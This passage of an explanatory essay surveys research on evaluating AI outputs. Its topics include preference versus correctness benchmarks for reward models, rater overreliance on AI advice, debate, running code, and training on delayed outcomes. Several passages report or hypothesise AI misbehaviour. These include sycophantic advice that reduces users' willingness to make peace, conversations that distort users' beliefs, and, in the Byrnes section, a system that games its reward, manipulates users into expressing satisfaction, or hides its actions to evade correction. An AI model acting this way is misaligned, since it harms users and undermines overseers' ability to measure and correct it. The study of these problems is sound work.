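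Voters may have had good reasons for some of those choices. A longer answer to an open question often contains more useful information, and a person asking how to plan a garden may want the detail. The preference for length becomes a problem when a reward model learns it from such questions and applies it to code.

### Tests of what people prefer and tests of what is correct

Frick and colleagues built their benchmark to test for human preference and correctness separately. One half contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on replies from 20 models, and a reward model scores well by predicting the votes. The other half uses 2,555 problems from existing tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. Four language models supplied 32 answers to each problem, and each answer is labelled correct or incorrect by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.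 A reward model scores well on this half by ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

The team then tested which half better predicts how good a model becomes after training on a reward model's choices. They used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and nine reward models. For each of 8,000 prompts, every reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of picks. They put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. Four of the nine copies received slightly lower ratings than the original Llama, but the differences were within the margin of error.

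Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot. Accuracy on the correctness half also predicted the results, but less well, and mathematics was the most useful subject.

The experiment shows that a reward model good at predicting votes produces a model that wins votes. It does not show that preference is the better guide to quality, because the final measure was itself a vote. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, their correlation with the preference half weakened slightly and their correlation with the correctness half did not change, which suggests that part of the preference half's advantage came from style.

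In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how often reward models pick the correct answer. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones and must give the right one the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The method of labelling answers varied by subject. Programs checked whether an answer obeyed an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter u, and the researchers reviewed every maths problem by hand. Labels for factual accuracy are less reliable because they depended on two language models agreeing. Some further questions have several equally good answers, such as colours of the rainbow, and a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another. The best reward model averaged 84.1% on the benchmark but only 66.3%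 on exact instructions.

The researchers had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per prompt. The average score of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. So a test of correctness predicts well how useful a reward model is for choosing among finished answers.

The benchmark score predicts much less about training. The team used 17 of the reward models to train a model with reinforcement learning, starting from an average test score of 54.1. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised the model's average to about 60. Some top scorers did worse than that because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude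 that a decent score is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. Together, the two benchmarks give developers a fairly clear rule that human votes can be used to predict votes, and correctness to predict correctness, but neither can replace the other.

### Time, practice and expertise

There is little evidence that giving raters more time makes them more accurate. Shi and colleagues found that workers took much longer without becoming consistently more accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read long answers by an early version of GPT-4 and then researched the claims online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be right tend to look for evidence that supports it, and they find some. These studies don't show that extra time is useless, because the people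 who took longer were often also using different tools. But extra time probably helps most when raters use it to look for errors in the answer.

Expertise helps when the rater knows something that the model doesn't. An influential earlier experiment found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They argue that the successful participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy raises the score without anyone finding the model's errors by questioning it, and its advantage shrinks as models know more.

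A developer also cannot easily pick out the correct judgements by asking experts how sure they are. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts rated research and reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Their confidence averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Familiarity with the subject did not predict correctness either.

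### Critiques and other advice from a model

A model can read faster than a person and point out suspicious lines. The best-known example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, which writes critiques of code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but teams of people and CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. If the person adds nothing, the company might as well use the critic's verdict directly, and the check then depends on a model's judgement.

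In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues looked for a form of assistance that would leave the person's own judgement intact. They tested ten, which showed different combinations of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Workers relied too much on the AI when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

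This mattered most on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided workers 71.3%. A system that used the workers' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest was right 89.3% of the time overall, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Giving the workers evidence raised the system's accuracy to 91.3%. As workers improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and more leading forms of advice made their judgments worse.

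Shi and colleagues found that AI advice can make raters worse at catching the AI's errors even when their overall accuracy barely changes. In one condition, workers saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. Overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%. On the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right by itself, the panels of workers improved by 7.3 points, which added about 4.8 points to overall accuracy. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which subtracted about 5.6 points. The panels' answers had become more like Sonnet's, which made them less useful as a check on it. The same happened when Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned workers to conditions at random, so differences between the workers may explain some of the result,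 but the pattern appeared with both kinds of help.

In many of these cases, the list shown to workers included the correct answer. On the deception task, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another listed candidate was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they were not simply following its ranking. Presumably they preferred the wrong candidate because it came with a better argument.

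Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), AI advice raised people's accuracy under most, but not all, of the phrasings tested. An older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Workers with the explanations were faster than those with the search engine and about as accurate, but they trusted the explanations too much when these were wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but did not make workers significantly more accurate than a search engine did.

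### Debate between models

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, so that the judge can follow an argument without being able to produce it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether reading a debate helps people choose the correct answer. They gave 507 people questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one answer,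 which was false half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate, because the debate group started, by chance, ten points below the comparison group. Its nine-point lead at the end is a safer estimate. Even after reading both sides, people were wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy after the debate rose to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy. Unlike the social-science experts, participants who were more confident were also more accurate. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the same pool. Perhaps hearing the opposing case helps people judge how likely their own answer is to be wrong.

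Language models made less reliable judges. After reading debates, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Earlier experiments with debate also gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it often did no better than asking the judge directly.

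Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which people read a model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually right. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Hearing both sides helps a rater who has no idea which is right, but a rater may become less accurate by doubting a mostly reliable model.

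All of these aids also have to work on models that keep improving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, even as they become better critics. It also cites tests of several oversight methods, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Training on ratings can itself make wrong answers more convincing, and therefore harder for the same raters to catch in later rounds.

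### Running the output

Raters can test software by using it, an aid that does not depend on argument. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with websites and games written by AI. An AI agent clicks, types and scrolls through the application for up to 30 steps, and a language model then judges the recording together with the code. People supplied the answer keys. Because the judges were models, the study measures how much the extra evidence helps a model, not how much it would help a human reviewer.

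The first set of reference answers was 6,858 choices between two websites by users who had spent between one and ten minutes trying them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted the user's choice 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% when it was also given a screenshot, and 69.1% when it was given the recording. A reward model trained on such data improved from 68.2% to 70.2%. With OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna as the judge, the recording made no detectable difference. These gains are modest, and users' choices evidently depend mostly on other factors.

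For the second key, the team collected 412 requirements from sessions in which people built games with an AI, such as that a player must be able to stand on a platform. Human annotators confirmed whether each requirement worked in a given version of the game. Judges who read only the code recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements and 91.0% of the working ones, an average of 77.0%. Judges who also played the game recognised 71.1% and 92.1%, an average of 81.6%. Nearly all the improvement came from recognising more of the broken requirements.

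The recordings helped even more with repairs. An agent that checked its own work fixed 75.5% of broken requirements within five attempts if it could play the game, and 55.4% if it could only reread its code. Chi and colleagues also trained a model using a reward model that saw recordings but no code. Compared with a model trained using a code-only reward model, it wrote 35.7% less code, and the share of its websites that failed to build was 11.5% rather than 18.7%. A reward model that cannot see the code has less opportunity to reward its length.

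Running an output can still miss faults. The judges failed to identify almost three in ten broken requirements. In an earlier benchmark that Chi and colleagues describe, an agent that tested websites did worse than the best judges who never touched them, because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its tests. The key for broken games also came from users' complaints, so it contains only faults that somebody noticed. A test of 30 steps can't reveal faults that appear only later. A reviewer who runs the billing patch on one customer's change of plan will see a double charge at once, but will not see an annual renewal go wrong unless somebody simulates one.

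### What raters catch and what they miss

People do best when a fault is visible or when they can tell from everyday experience what could go wrong. On household-robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, the panels in the study by Shi and colleagues correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the panels accepted. Part of this difference is due to caution, because the panels also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, but they were still more accurate overall. In simulated cases of insider trading, the panels correctly cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and wrongly called two honest reports deceptive that Sonnet cleared. But Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that the panels missed, and the panels caught none that Sonnet missed.

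Raters miss faults hidden by good writing, such as a factual error in an assertive paragraph, and faults they would have to look for, such as a dead link. They also find it easier to reject bad work than to rank good work. In the forecasting study, raters' scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than at distinguishing between strong ones. This is a problem for companies that use ratings to compare their best models, because those models' outputs are mostly good.

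Lists like this are a poor guide to any single case. Shi and colleagues tried using a prompt based on earlier findings to assign items in advance to people or a model. The prompt assigned everyday fraud and emotional manipulation to people, and sabotage hidden in routine technical work to a model. On the robot and deception tasks, this method and one based on the model's own consistency both missed the same roughly 59% of errors that people could have corrected.

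## Whether ratings given now forecast later results

A reviewer choosing between two billing patches is predicting what the staff will do as well as how the code will perform. For example, one patch may need somebody to run a correction script on the first of every month, so how well it works depends on whether the staff remember.

The results of advice depend on whether people follow it. Suppose a strict exercise plan raises fitness by 10 points for people who stick to it, but only 30% do. An easier plan raises it by 5 points, and 80% stick to it. If people who give up gain nothing, the average gain is 3 points from the strict plan and 4 from the easier one. A rater who assumes that everyone follows advice will prefer the worse plan.

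### Guessing what the agent will do next

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in the training of AI agents in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their main example, a rater compares two short clips of a self-driving car, one on a direct road along the edge of a cliff and one on a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better if the car can copy the clip exactly and drive perfectly afterwards. If the rater chooses the cliff road on that assumption but the trained car drives only moderately well, training on that preference may send the car over the edge.

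A smaller example shows how large the mistake can be. An agent can take a safe step, which leads to a reward of 0, or a risky step, after which it must choose between an action that earns 10 and one that loses 10. The rater sees only the first step. If the agent later picks the winning action with probability p, the risky step is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, so it beats the safe step only when p is above one half. A rater who imagines a perfect agent values the risky step at 10, but an agent that chooses well 40% of the time will lose 2 on average. Raters can also be too pessimistic. If the agent would choose well 80% of the time, a rater who prefers the safe step gives up an average gain of 6.

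Dandekar and colleagues also calculated the most an agent can lose from one such error. Let δ be the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight given to a reward that arrives one step later. In the worst case, the error makes the agent choose that action every time it reaches the situation, and it loses at most δ per visit. Later visits count for less, so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, that limit is ten times the original error. The proof covers a simplified case in which raters make no random mistakes and the trained agent obeys every preference.

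Earlier theories assumed either that raters judge only what happens in the clip or that they judge each action as if perfect play will follow. In an experiment with human raters, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. This shows that ratings depend on a forecast of what the agent will do after the clip ends, which the clip can't confirm. It doesn't show that raters usually expect too much. Developers could help by telling raters what they know about how capable the agent is likely to be after training.

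### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Checking a forecast about research is expensive because someone has to do the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid people to do it in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study by the same team, experts had scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by human researchers and the others by a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts gave the AI ideas higher scores.

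For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, which the team assigned at random within the topics that the researcher preferred. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and each submitted the code and a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows:

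| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these differences. On effectiveness, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 points behind. The human ideas finished with higher averages on all four measures, but with only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, chance could account for that lead. Counting every review as separate evidence makes the lead look firmer on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

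On three of the four measures, the average ratings of the human ideas hardly changed after the work, but the experts could not tell which ideas would succeed. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after the work was 0.02 for the human ideas and 0.17 for the AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so those that reviewers found most exciting beforehand tended to score lower than the others afterwards. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas. A measured correlation of 0.17 across 24 ideas is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

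Some of the original reviewers scored ideas without really forecasting whether they would work. One wrote that an idea was "pretty hard to predict" and would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. A score given on that condition leaves out the chance of failure. If an idea deserves 8 when it works and 2 when it doesn't, and it has a 30% chance of working, its expected score is 3.8, but a reviewer who assumes success would give it 8.

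Reviewers could have found other problems from the start. One AI idea called for tests on a dataset that did not exist, which a search could have revealed. Reviewers of the finished projects also complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and results that might not generalise. Reviewers of the bare ideas had almost entirely overlooked these points. The fall in scores therefore reflects both wrong forecasts and flaws that more careful reading might have caught.

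Six of the AI ideas included evaluation by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A reviewer had praised one of these plans for its use of native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation. The first reviewer had misjudged what the researcher would be willing to do. Si and colleagues still found the same gap when they left out these six ideas.

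The people who worked on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for human ideas. That could have lowered the AI ideas' scores, although reviewers found the two sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. The later scores are also ratings made in hindsight, not direct measurements, and reviewers scored each project separately instead of comparing two. Since the AI ideas came from a 2024 model and covered only prompting, the study is a poor guide to the quality of AI research ideas in late 2026. It is better evidence of how hard it is for reviewers to judge untested ideas, because that difficulty does not depend much on which model wrote them.

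### Picking the idea that worked

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules, that a conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. They gave people descriptions that left out the results and asked which method had done better on most of the benchmarks. The published results determine the correct answer, so it doesn't depend on taste.

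The team gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in language processing, and five of them judged each pair. Each judgement took about nine minutes. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin. Accuracy reached only 60.0% even when Wen and colleagues counted just the most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing everyone's results.

Individual researchers matched the majority of their five-person panel 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins. The experts had only a weak shared view, and it did not help them. Mathematical complexity often misled them by making some ineffective methods look promising.

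A language model did better than the experts after training on results. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs, or 64.4%. A lead of seven pairs could be luck, but the model also scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which luck can't plausibly explain. Before this training, it was right about half the time. An answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two descriptions swapped places. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering brought no improvement.

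Published papers tend to report new methods that beat old ones, so a model might score well just by choosing the newer idea. The trained model was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, though it was slightly biased towards longer descriptions. The team also tested it on 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas that researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out. It got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%.

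So it is possible to forecast some research results well from a description, but the successful forecaster had learned from thousands of results, not from experts' choices. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with a small model of 8 billion parameters, and proposes using it to shortlist ideas before anyone runs the experiments. This seems sensible, because a forecaster that is right 77% of the time can help a laboratory decide what to try first and save it a lot of wasted work. The laboratory would still need to run the experiments, since the forecaster would be wrong about nearly a quarter of the pairs.

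### Whether people follow advice, and whether it helps

When people ask for personal advice, the rater is often the person who will act on it. That should make it easier to forecast whether the advice will be followed, because people know something about their own intentions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. The rest, a randomly assigned comparison group, talked to it about hobbies and interests. Participants rated the conversation straight away and answered further questions two to three weeks later.

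By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Participants who had said they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report doing so. Participants were also somewhat more likely to report following surprising advice. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not improve the prediction once the analysis included people's intentions. A high rating for value may still reflect an intention to act, but a developer who wants to know whether people will follow advice would do better to ask them directly.

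To forecast later results, a rating has to predict whether the advice helps as well as whether people follow it. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into a single measure of well-being and found no lasting benefit from discussing a personal problem. People who had done so felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, and there was no detectable difference at follow-up.

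People who followed the advice did report better well-being than people who didn't. When asked weeks later whether the advice had made them feel better, they also rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale. Both differences were just as large in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Without the hobby group for comparison, the advice would have looked successful even when judged by these later results.

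In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular Reddit replies, both overall and on effectiveness. GPT-4o also beat its successor, GPT-5, on nearly every measure. The experts may well be right that GPT-4o gives better advice than a Reddit thread, but their ranking doesn't measure whether either kind of advice leaves people better off than a chat about an unrelated topic such as gardening.

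Luettgau and colleagues had more success with forecasts of harm. They trained a model on safety ratings from clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, and used it to screen all of GPT-4o's messages. On manual review, 0.09% of the messages were potentially harmful, and the screening had stopped these from reaching anyone. At follow-up, about 6% to 8% of people had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. This fits the professionals' view that the remaining advice was safe. The study could not test whether the messages they would have rejected were harmful, because nobody received them.

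The quality of advice can affect whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But people like advice that tells them they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on disputes with friends, relatives and others. In the first, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that took the user's side or one that did not.

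In both experiments, people rated the supportive AI's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 people, and again found that people were less willing to repair relationships.

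These results show that an answer can earn a higher rating while making people less willing to make peace, but they don't show that the relationships suffered. The researchers measured everything right after the exchange, so they know only what people said they would do. In the discussions of real conflicts, the other AI had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so the experiment compared approval with disapproval rather than with balanced advice. Some of those users may have had nothing to apologise for. Each person also saw only one kind of AI, so nobody chose between the two.

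### Thumbs-up votes on Claude's answers

Companies rarely follow their users for weeks, but many let them rate a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Another copy of Claude graded each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, from none to severe. A conversation could have such potential if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's theory that relatives were spying on them, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

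Severe potential for distortion is rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared at that level in about one in 1,300. But among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up votes than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so it does not arise merely because people who ask about relationships vote more generously than people who ask about code.

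A favourable vote in such a case may be justified, since someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may be glad of it for years. Each vote applies to a whole conversation, so it does not show which reply the user liked, and the user had no alternative reply for comparison. Anthropic adds that voters may differ from other users, and that very good and very bad conversations are probably over-represented among rated conversations.

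Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the reward models used in training show this apparent preference. They had Claude write 3,600 prompts that invited distorting answers, such as a user asking to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest from a growing number of them. As the number grows, the share of distorting answers among its picks should rise if the reward model favours them and fall if it disfavours them.

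The share of distorting answers hardly changed when a standard reward model, trained to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless, did the choosing, even from all 32 answers. This is less worrying than the result for users' votes, but training with a reward model that is neutral about a fault does little to remove it. The prompts were also artificial, and the model that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference between them, which could hide a weak preference in either direction.

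### When the user never notices

A later rating should be better informed, since the user has seen some of the consequences. Sharma and colleagues could check this in the few conversations with signs of actual distortion. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say that they immediately regretted it or that it didn't sound like them. The share of thumbs-up votes was well below average in conversations with signs that the user's actions or value judgements had been distorted.

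Part of this drop comes from how the researchers found these cases. They often looked for expressions of regret, and a person who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to vote thumbs up. The low votes therefore show that people who regret an outcome say so when they vote. The votes can't be used to estimate how many people would come to regret such advice, because a user who regrets it may never return to the conversation.

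Some users who had adopted false beliefs thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. The apparent consequences included lost money and legal trouble. Yet most of these users went on believing, and they did not connect the damage with the advice. The share of thumbs-up votes in such conversations stayed above average.

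Waiting therefore improves a rating only if the rater learns what went wrong and what caused it. Customers in the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues could take a television home and discover that it lacked a feature, but somebody who believes in an imaginary conspiracy may interpret every setback as further proof of it. Similarly, if a billing patch overcharges every customer by a penny, nobody may complain, and a reviewer who sees no complaints after six months will be more confident in the patch than before. Comparing the invoices with the correct totals would expose the error in minutes.

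## How delayed outcomes work as a check, and how they mislead

A company that waits six months to judge a billing patch has to choose an outcome to measure, record it, work out whether the patch caused it, and estimate what would have happened with a different patch. A mistake in any of these steps can make the worse patch look better.

Suppose the reviewer preferred patch A, which is shorter than patch B, and 12,000 customers will change plans mid-month over the six months. The company could count complaints, refunds, hours of repair work or wrong invoices. The patch is meant to produce correct bills, so the company measures the share of plan changes that lead to a wrong invoice.

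Somebody has to find the wrong invoices to record this outcome. Suppose each patch handles 6,000 changes. Patch A overcharges on 1% of them (60 errors), and patch B undercharges on 2% (120 errors). If half of the overcharged customers complain and almost none of the undercharged ones do, the company hears about 30 errors from A and hardly any from B, so it wrongly picks B. An accountant who recalculated every invoice would find that B made twice as many errors as A.

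In the fourth month the tax rate changes, and an employee loads the new rate a week late, which makes another 300 invoices wrong. Neither patch caused these errors. The company can find the cause of each error by checking the wrong invoices one by one, because a programmer can retrace how the code reached each total. Nobody can trace a divorce back to one sentence from a chatbot in this way.

The late tax rate could do the most damage when the company compares error rates. Suppose it had given patch A to everyone and compared the result with the previous six months, when the old program got 3% of these invoices wrong. Patch A's own 120 errors and the 300 from the tax rate would add up to 420 in 12,000, or 3.5%, so the patch would seem to have made billing worse. Assigning customers to the two patches at random is safer. The tax mistake then spoils about 150 invoices in each group, and the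 totals are 210 for A and 270 for B. The gap is still 60, and the company can find it without tracing any errors to their cause. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the people who chatted about hobbies served as the comparison group for personal advice.

With software, the company can also rerun each plan change through the other patch to see what invoice that patch would have produced. A person who has followed one exercise plan for six months can't go back and follow the other instead, so for most outputs the comparison has to be between different people.

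### The case for rewarding consequences

Developers can also train models on the outcomes they use to check outputs. Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will have to learn this way to go far beyond human knowledge. Today an expert typically judges a piece of health advice or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it, which they call "human prejudgement". A model trained on these judgements learns what experts expect to work. If it finds a better strategy that the experts don't appreciate, they mark the strategy down and training discourages it, so the experts' understanding limits how well the model can perform.

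The researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at picking the better of two AI methods, so a model trained on their preferences would have learned little about which methods work.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history that people got past old ways of thinking by running experiments and observing the results. A model trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Silver and Sutton's modern example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proof system. AlphaProof is good evidence for learning from something other than human opinion, but weaker evidence for learning from delayed outcomes, because a proof checker returns results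 quickly and without noise.

Silver and Sutton propose replacing prejudgement with "grounded rewards", which come from the environment after the model has acted. A health assistant could learn from resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can supply such rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton expect this to teach an assistant more than an expert's opinion of the recipe would. Their proposal therefore keeps human judgement but moves it to after the consequences are known.

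No single measurement captures what a user wants, so one proposal is to let the user steer the reward. For example, if a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a score, then adjust the combination if the user was later dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of learning from measurements.

### Which consequences to reward

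Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, agrees that systems trained on experience could become extremely capable, but objects that the proposal leaves open which consequences to reward. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the system can raise it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the result of a Spanish exam five years later, bribing the examiner works as well as teaching Spanish.

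Byrnes thinks that adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not help, because a capable system could also pressure or manipulate the user into expressing satisfaction. Letting a network choose among a hundred measurements does not help either if, for every combination, the system could score well by doing something disastrous. Rewarding only short-term results would limit the danger, and some researchers favour a version of this, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

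Silver and Sutton answer part of this in advance. They expect people to correct a bad reward as problems appear, much as people change the goals they set for each other when somebody games them, but they concede that this guarantees nothing. Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for current systems, but he expects it to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. They disagree about systems that don't exist yet, and neither side has an experiment that could settle the dispute.

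A more modest version of Byrnes's point already applies to checking quality. An outcome verifies only what somebody measured, and the check is no longer independent if the system can change the measurement. If the company counted complaints, a coding agent could lower the count by making the complaints form harder to find.

### Systems trained on later results

Meta used clicks to train a model for its advertising tool, which suggests variations on an advertiser's text. As Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, advertisers had often tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The team paired these texts, labelled the one with the higher click rate as the winner, and fitted a reward model with the same Bradley-Terry method that developers use for preference ratings. They then used the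 reward model to train a small Llama 2 model, with a penalty for long texts. The procedure is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the clicks of thousands of Facebook users decide the winner of each pair.

Meta tested the new model for ten weeks in 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, randomly giving each one either that model or one trained to imitate a curated set of advertisements. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The test doesn't show that training on clicks works better than training on ratings, because neither model had trained on ratings. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more text variations, and Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from. The experiment measures the overall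 effect of giving advertisers the new model, which is what Meta needed to know, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the model's writing.

Forecasts are easier to judge, since an event either happens or doesn't. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The model estimated each probability using only articles published before a cut-off date, and its reward was higher the closer its estimate was to the outcome. It was then tested on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 after. A model about seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training.

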